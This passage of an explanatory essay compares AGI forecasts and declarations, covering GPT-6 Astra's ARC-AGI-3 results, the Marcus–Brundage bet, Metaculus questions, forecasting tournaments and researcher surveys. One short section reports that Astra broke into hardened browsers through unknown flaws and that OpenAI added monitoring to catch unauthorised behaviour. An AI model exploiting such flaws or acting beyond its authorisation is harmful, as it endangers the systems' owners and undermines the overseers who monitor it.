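| Altman | "Automated AI research intern" | September 2026 | October 2025 | OpenAI | Met, by OpenAI's own metrics |
| Altman | "True automated AI researcher" | March 2028 | October 2025 | OpenAI | Open; OpenAI reports strong progress |
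| Amodei | "Better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" | January 2027 to January 2028 | January 2025 | Nobody named | Open |
| Amodei | AI replaces the work of all software developers | January 2027 | January 2026 | Nobody named; payrolls would give some evidence | Not met, with weeks to go |
| Amodei | "Nobel-level" research in multiple fields | January 2028 | January 2026 | Nobody named; scientists in each field could | Open; strongest case in mathematics |
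| Amodei | Half of white-collar jobs disappear | January 2031 | January 2026 | Labour statisticians | Open |

Only one of these forecasts has a declared result, and the company that set the target also judged whether it was met. The forecast in the last row differs from the rest because it depends as much on how employers behave as on what AI can do.

The company heads' forecasts deserve to be taken seriously, even though they have products to sell. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, while most other people had expected slower progress than occurred. Things the leaders promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months. If the same delay applied to Amodei's one-year forecast about software developers, it would come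 true between January 2027 and January 2029. Todd's range comes from much shorter forecasts, however, and may not apply to this one.

### AGI has arrived several times

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They had tested an early version of GPT-4 on mathematics, programming, law, medicine and other subjects, and thought it could reasonably be seen as an early, still incomplete AGI. That October, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, made the claim without that qualification in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an essay in the magazine Noema. They compared the chatbots of the day to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer despite its faults. Tyler Cowen gave his verdict on o3 in April 2025.

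In March 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said on a podcast that AGI had arrived, pointing to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026). On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed everyone to "the AGI era". He thought people might later decide that AGI had arrived "about this time", perhaps with this model. Three days later, Huang wrote that "AGI has arrived".

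These people can't all be right about the date. If Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right, AGI arrived three years before Huang's September announcement. The two men explained that by AGI they meant breadth: the models could handle many topics, tasks and languages, and people could instruct them in new ones. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a threshold. 吴 distinguishes "Astra is AGI", a technical claim that others can check, from "we are in the AGI era", a judgement about a period of history that leaves plenty of room for interpretation.

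### What Astra did on ARC-AGI-3

Brockman did boast about one result, a near-perfect score on a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark goes back to *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a 2019 paper by the AI researcher François Chollet. Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed judging a system by how efficiently it acquires new skills. If one player reaches a given standard at chess after 50 games and another after 50,000, they are equally good, but the first learned far more efficiently. Legg and Hutter's formula, by contrast, adds up the rewards an agent collects.

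ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. The foundation runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal, and then plan how to reach it. In one game, the player crosses a maze with guards and moving patrols. The foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions that successful players needed on each level. An AI that reaches the goal by trying everything scores badly because it uses too many actions.

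Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was abrupt. In a blog post from the spring of 2026, *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, ddxgz reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. The previous version, ARC-AGI-2, had remained difficult for only a little longer. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24%. Astra scores 95%, though without the competition's limits on computing.

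Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard test software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. It scored 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's systems. The adapted software preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories. Reasoning effort explains little of the difference, because Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapted software and effort set to "none", far above its best result under standard conditions.

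The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the lower score as undercutting OpenAI's claim, which is a bit unfair. The human players could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, so the higher score is arguably better for comparing the model with people. The standard software is better for comparing different companies' models because it tests them all the same way. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with either setup.

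With the adapted software, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, and admits it was wrong. This is a strong result on Chollet's own idea of intelligence, though the action count doesn't include whatever Astra learned in training before it saw the games. It also fits what Legg said in that early interview when asked for a sign that human-level AI was within five years. He suggested a machine that could learn a really wide range of games from raw perception and transfer its understanding between them.

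When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this for Astra. The games are closed worlds with fixed rules and definite goals. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that they measure only fluid intelligence, and said he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. Astra would also fail Legg's second stage if people found even one such thing.

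Astra's other scores vary a lot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to ordinary office work. 吴 concludes that Astra excels where the rules are clear and often fails where procedures are long and goals vague. That may well be true, but these two scores aren't enough to show it, because the people who write a benchmark decide how hard it is. Without a score for office workers on AutomationBench, we can't tell whether 41.4% is above or below human level. Astra's predecessor scored 18.1%, so performance on office work has improved too. The AutomationBench result still matters for Brockman's claim, because OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and AutomationBench is much closer to that than maze games are.

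### Gary Marcus's bets

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, responded to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus has spent years trying to get optimists to accept definitions and bet money on them.

In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (2022), Wadhwa and Marcus offered to bet against Musk's expectation of AGI by 2029. Two years later, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025. In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus describes how an investor raised the stake of a new bet to $10 million. Musk didn't take either bet, and he would have lost the second.

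Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a bet with Marcus. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on December 30, 2024, lists the bet's ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, and both men agree that this would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. A panel of judges will decide, so any count today is only an estimate.

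| Task | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twist | Plausible, but a proper test needs unseen films |
| Read a new novel and explain characters' motives | Plausible; Astra finds details in novel-length texts almost perfectly, which is only part of the task |
| Write newspaper-quality short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions | Plausible |
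| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Probably met for puzzle games, on the ARC-AGI-3 result |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Plausible; one invented case would spoil a brief |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Doubtful; Astra scored 53.3% on the main FrontierCode test |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | A matter of the judges' taste |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | A matter of the judges' taste |
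| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries | A strong candidate in mathematics |
| Turn written proofs into a form that software can verify | Very probably met |

The last two rows depend largely on one event. AGI Society reports that, within days of Huang's post, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model stronger than Astra had produced the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science and how much people had helped.

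Today Brundage has the proofs and perhaps the games on a strict count, and seven of the ten tasks on a generous one, which leaves out only the code, the books and the screenplays. He needs eight to win. If the judges reject both the books and the screenplays, he needs all the other tasks, and the bet could depend on whether AI can write bug-free code.

Marcus put up $2,000 against Brundage's $20,000. If p is the probability that Brundage wins, the bet breaks even when p × 2,000 = (1 − p) × 20,000, or p = 20/22, about 91%. The bet favors Marcus at any lower probability, so his acceptance shows only that he thought Brundage's chances were under 91%. Both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result decides only which charities get the money. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance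 of winning.

Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and accuses independent critics like Marcus of moving the goalposts. The objection is fair, since hardly anyone can write a Pulitzer-calibre book. The accusation doesn't apply to the bet, because Marcus published its tasks 20 months before Astra came out. But he had also helped write the 2025 definition based on ten human abilities, and in September he chose to cite the bet.

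### What changed in September

OpenAI handled Astra differently from its earlier models because of Astra's abilities, and would have had the same reasons to do so if Brockman had never mentioned AGI. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity after tests in which it broke into hardened browsers through previously unknown flaws. It therefore released Astra to a limited set of organisations first, made it refuse advanced hacking tasks, and added monitoring to catch unauthorised behaviour.

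The declarations are harder to connect to any decision. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had not depended on AGI since April. OpenAI kept working towards its March 2028 target for an automated researcher, and six weeks after Huang's post, Hassabis still put AGI two to three years away.

Investors may be the exception. Huang's post praised the Nvidia systems that had trained Astra and mentioned the next ones, and 吴 reads this as an argument for buying more chips. A year earlier, Nvidia had announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia hardware. But Huang posted three days after Astra's release, so if investors responded, it would be hard to tell whether they were reacting to the word "AGI" or to the model.

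## Do forecasts with precise criteria agree?

Brockman and Huang could announce AGI without a test because nobody had to rule on whether they were right, but forecasting platforms need one to settle their questions. Question writers have tried listing tasks that a system must pass, naming a judge, and describing the work that machines would take over.

### Lists of tests

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has two much-quoted questions about AGI. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the site, wrote the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). One system has to do four things:

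- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize, in a former chatbot contest
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test common sense by asking, for example, what "it" means in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big"
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
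- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, wrote the harder one, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). It has a different list:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, with images and audio as well as text, against judges who are trying to expose the machine
- control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from ordinary instructions
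- answer exam questions in many subjects with 90% accuracy on average and at least 75% in each
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer

Both questions require a "unified" system. Barnett's example is a system that can explain its exam answers and name the car parts as it works. The requirement excludes a chatbot, a robot controller and a programming tool that a developer has simply put behind one menu. It's harder to apply to today's agents, which routinely use other software.

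The lists don't remove the need for judgement either. Metaculus administrators decide whether a Turing test was well designed. A credible statement by the system's developers can also settle Barnett's question, as can a majority vote by Barnett and two AI experts he chooses.

The weak question is still open because its exam, Turing test and game criteria are formally unmet, even though AI does not lack the abilities that Aguirre had in mind. Language models scored above 90% on Winograd schemas years ago, and a model that solves research-level mathematics would have no trouble with the SAT. But companies train their models on much of the internet, which almost certainly includes more than ten SAT exams, too many for the exam criterion. Commercial chatbots give themselves away in a Turing test by admitting that they are AI, or by lecturing a judge who asks about chemical weapons. Astra's results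 on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it could learn Montezuma's Revenge, but someone would have to test it under Aguirre's conditions. Companies have little reason to meet these three criteria.

The forecasts show some signs of this. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up a 2022 forecasting tournament, recorded both medians at the time, so they can be compared with later ones:

| Date of forecast | Weak question, median | Stronger question, median | Stronger question, middle half of the forecast |
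|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| December 2026 | | April 2030 | |

The median forecast for the weak question hardly changed in four years, even though AI improved greatly. That makes sense if forecasters are mostly predicting when someone will make the effort to meet the question's conditions.

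The median date for the stronger question became about three years later during 2025, then about three years earlier during 2026. Barnett's criteria stayed the same, so neither shift came from a new definition. Forecasters changed their minds about AI, new forecasters joined, or people read the question differently.

A common complaint about both questions is that forecasters ignore the listed criteria and answer the title, using their own definitions of AGI. Metaculus users list the AI Futures Project's November forecast among the main factors for the stronger question, though that forecast is about automating AI research, not Turing tests or model cars. This is only weak evidence for the complaint, because faster AI research could also produce better robots.

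Passing the tasks on Barnett's list may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to fit the title. The tasks are all short, so a system could pass them and still be unable to do a job that takes months, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to benchmarks. A system that could do all office work might fail the list because it couldn't fit a small plastic wheel.

Comparing sites can also make forecasts appear to disagree when they don't. *When will the first general AI system be devised* is a copy of Barnett's question on Manifold, a play-money betting site, and has shown an expected date in 2036. That date is a mean, so a small chance of a very late date pulls it well past the median.

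Barnett later wrote a question that he considered clearer, with no robots or exams. It requires one Turing test of at least two hours, in which the judges and the human participants all understand how AI systems tend to fail. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the people. The test is much harder to pass by charm alone, but it is still short.

Metaculus has also tried avoiding a definition. Its indexes combine forecasts on several questions into a score from −100 to 100, with weights that the index's author chooses. For the AGI Readiness Index, workshop participants picked eight questions, including ones on outside audits and a public list of AI safety incidents. The organisers had told them to assume that AGI would arrive in 2030, so the index measures how prepared the world would be, not when AGI will arrive.

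### Asking a judge

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters (people with a proven record in earlier tournaments) and 89 experts on various risks. Participants were asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030, 2050 or 2100 that AGI exists. They were also asked when a single system would pass a list of tests much like those on Metaculus. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked about two larger changes.

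| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% |
| One system passes the list of tests (median) | 2060 | 2046 |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or transforms the world as much, by 2070 | 13% | 25% |
| World output in some year is over 15% above its previous peak, by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% |

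Linear interpolation between the 2050 and 2100 figures gives a median date for Bostrom's verdict of about 2077 among superforecasters and 2056 among experts. The superforecasters therefore expected a system to pass the tests about 17 years before Bostrom's verdict, and the experts about 10 years before. These estimates are rough because only about 30 superforecasters and 12 to 15 experts answered the Bostrom question.

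A judge can consider evidence that nobody anticipated when writing the question. But forecasters then have to predict the judge's decision as well as the technology. Bostrom might set a very high standard, or decide, as Altman nearly has, that the term isn't worth using.

In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute checked the forecasts that have since come due. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. On three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Across all 38 settled questions, which also covered climate and weapons, the groups were about equally accurate. The AI results are only a modest reason to prefer the experts' earlier dates, because all four depended on the speed of AI progress and so aren't independent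 tests.

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), uses a vote of its panellists, rather than Bostrom's judgement, to decide whether AGI exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. To qualify as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks. It can cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

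The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it does happen, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. It would be easy to quote this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", but the 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Treated as one forecast, the numbers give:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

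The overall median is the date by which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. Since 62.5% is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, the median is about 2057. This is approximate because the expert with the median probability and the one with the median date may be different people.

Even for this careful question, the definition of AGI is inconsistent. A footnote to the results describes AGI as a system that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar than the question's 90th percentile.

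The panel may also have underestimated current progress. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026, AI could complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The panel's AGI dates also predate Astra, because *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the next wave, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic backsliding instead.

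In an earlier LEAP question, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked experts what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match. The average prediction for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance. Critics objected that a vote share isn't a probability, since someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. The institute corrected its wording. For the 2026 AGI question, it avoided the problem by asking for the probability of a majority.

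### Replacing workers

A third approach describes AGI by the human work it could replace. The largest survey of this kind is Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in October 2025 but based on answers from 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. In the survey, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while full automation of labour means that, for every occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people.

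The researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation of labour a 50% chance by 2116. This 69-year gap is strange, because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. If machines can do every task, they should be able to do every job, or be close to it.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the think tank RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say the date for full automation is later because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" for both events, so this explanation can be right only if respondents ignored the instruction.

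Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences in the survey. People who answered about HLMI had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who answered about full automation first had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such a job probably leads people to give a later date. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it isn't a fluke of one sample.

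The answer format also affected the forecasts, even though the definition of HLMI was the same. Half the respondents named the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, such as 20 years ahead, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years.

These answers are also old. AlexChalk asked for newer surveys in July 2025 (*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024*), and Grace replied that results from 2024 should be out soon. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still called the 2023 survey the most recent large one.

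Transformative AI is a broader idea. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's widely used definition is software with at least as profound an impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution. The 2022 tournament's organisers made this checkable with their threshold of 15% growth, a rate at which an economy doubles in about five years. Cotra regarded HLMI as the stronger condition, because machines could transform the world by helping workers without replacing them. But the forecasters in the table above thought 15% growth less likely than AI that could replace human labour, so the order of these milestones depends on the criteria used to measure them.

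The AI Futures Project defines its Automated Coder milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because AI was handling longer tasks sooner than they had expected. Although the definition stayed the same, Kokotajlo also changed his mind about which benchmark result would satisfy it, cutting the required task length from three years to one. He estimated that task length was doubling every four months, so that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

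In November the group turned to the Superhuman AI Researcher, a milestone a company reaches when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now all think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

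Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this below 4%. This is a good reason to change a forecast, but the estimate covers only one company, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times.

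These milestones matter more than a Turing test, but outsiders can't easily check them, because no company is likely to dismiss all its researchers to test whether it would be worse off without them.

### Two kinds of spread

Some of these forecasts make it possible to change the event while keeping the forecasters the same, or the other way round.

| What differs | What stays the same | Gap between medians |
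|---|---|---|
| Passing tests or Bostrom's verdict | Superforecasters, 2022 | About 17 years |
| Passing tests or Bostrom's verdict | Experts, 2022 | About 10 years |
| Weak or stronger question | Metaculus forecasters, October 2022 | About 12 years |
| Weak or stronger question | Metaculus forecasters, October 2026 | About 3 years |
| All tasks or all occupations | AI researchers, 2023 | 69 years |
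| Superforecasters or experts | Passing tests, 2022 | 14 years |
| Superforecasters or experts | Bostrom's verdict, 2022 | About 21 years |
| Superforecasters or experts | LEAP's definition, 2026 | 3 years |

The 2022 tournament offers the fairest comparison because it varied both the event and the group of forecasters. Changing the event moved the median by 10 to 17 years, and changing the group moved it by 14 to 21. Definitions therefore mattered about as much as views on AI progress, or perhaps slightly less. The 69-year gap is much larger, but it's poor evidence that definitions matter, since the two definitions describe nearly the same event. It mostly shows how easily question wording and order can move a date.

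On Metaculus, the gap between the forecast dates for the two questions shrank from 12 years to three as both dates drew nearer, but it grew in proportion to the time left. The stronger milestone was forecast to be about three times as far away as the weak one in October 2022, and more than four times as far away in October 2026.

The wide ranges around many medians reflect each forecaster's own uncertainty rather than disagreement among forecasters. LEAP's range of 2039 to 2065, for example, shows how unsure a typical expert is about when AGI will arrive, and it would remain even if every expert gave identical answers.

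Group medians also hide disagreements between individuals, some of them large even when people have the same event in mind. Mowshowitz is close to the AI Futures Project on the Superhuman AI Researcher. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of it arriving in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is much further from the AI Futures Project. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gives about 20%, and his median for full automation is 2040.

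Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about whether AI can keep making AI research more productive without more chips or much new data. Kokotajlo thinks this feedback loop will probably produce large gains, while Erdil thinks the evidence for it is too weak. Past benchmark forecasts don't show who is right. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people with short timelines and people with long ones predicted that year's results about equally well. Erdil and Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, agreed on how fast the scores would rise but disagreed about what they meant for the real world.

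Their expectations for 2027 differ more clearly. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed.
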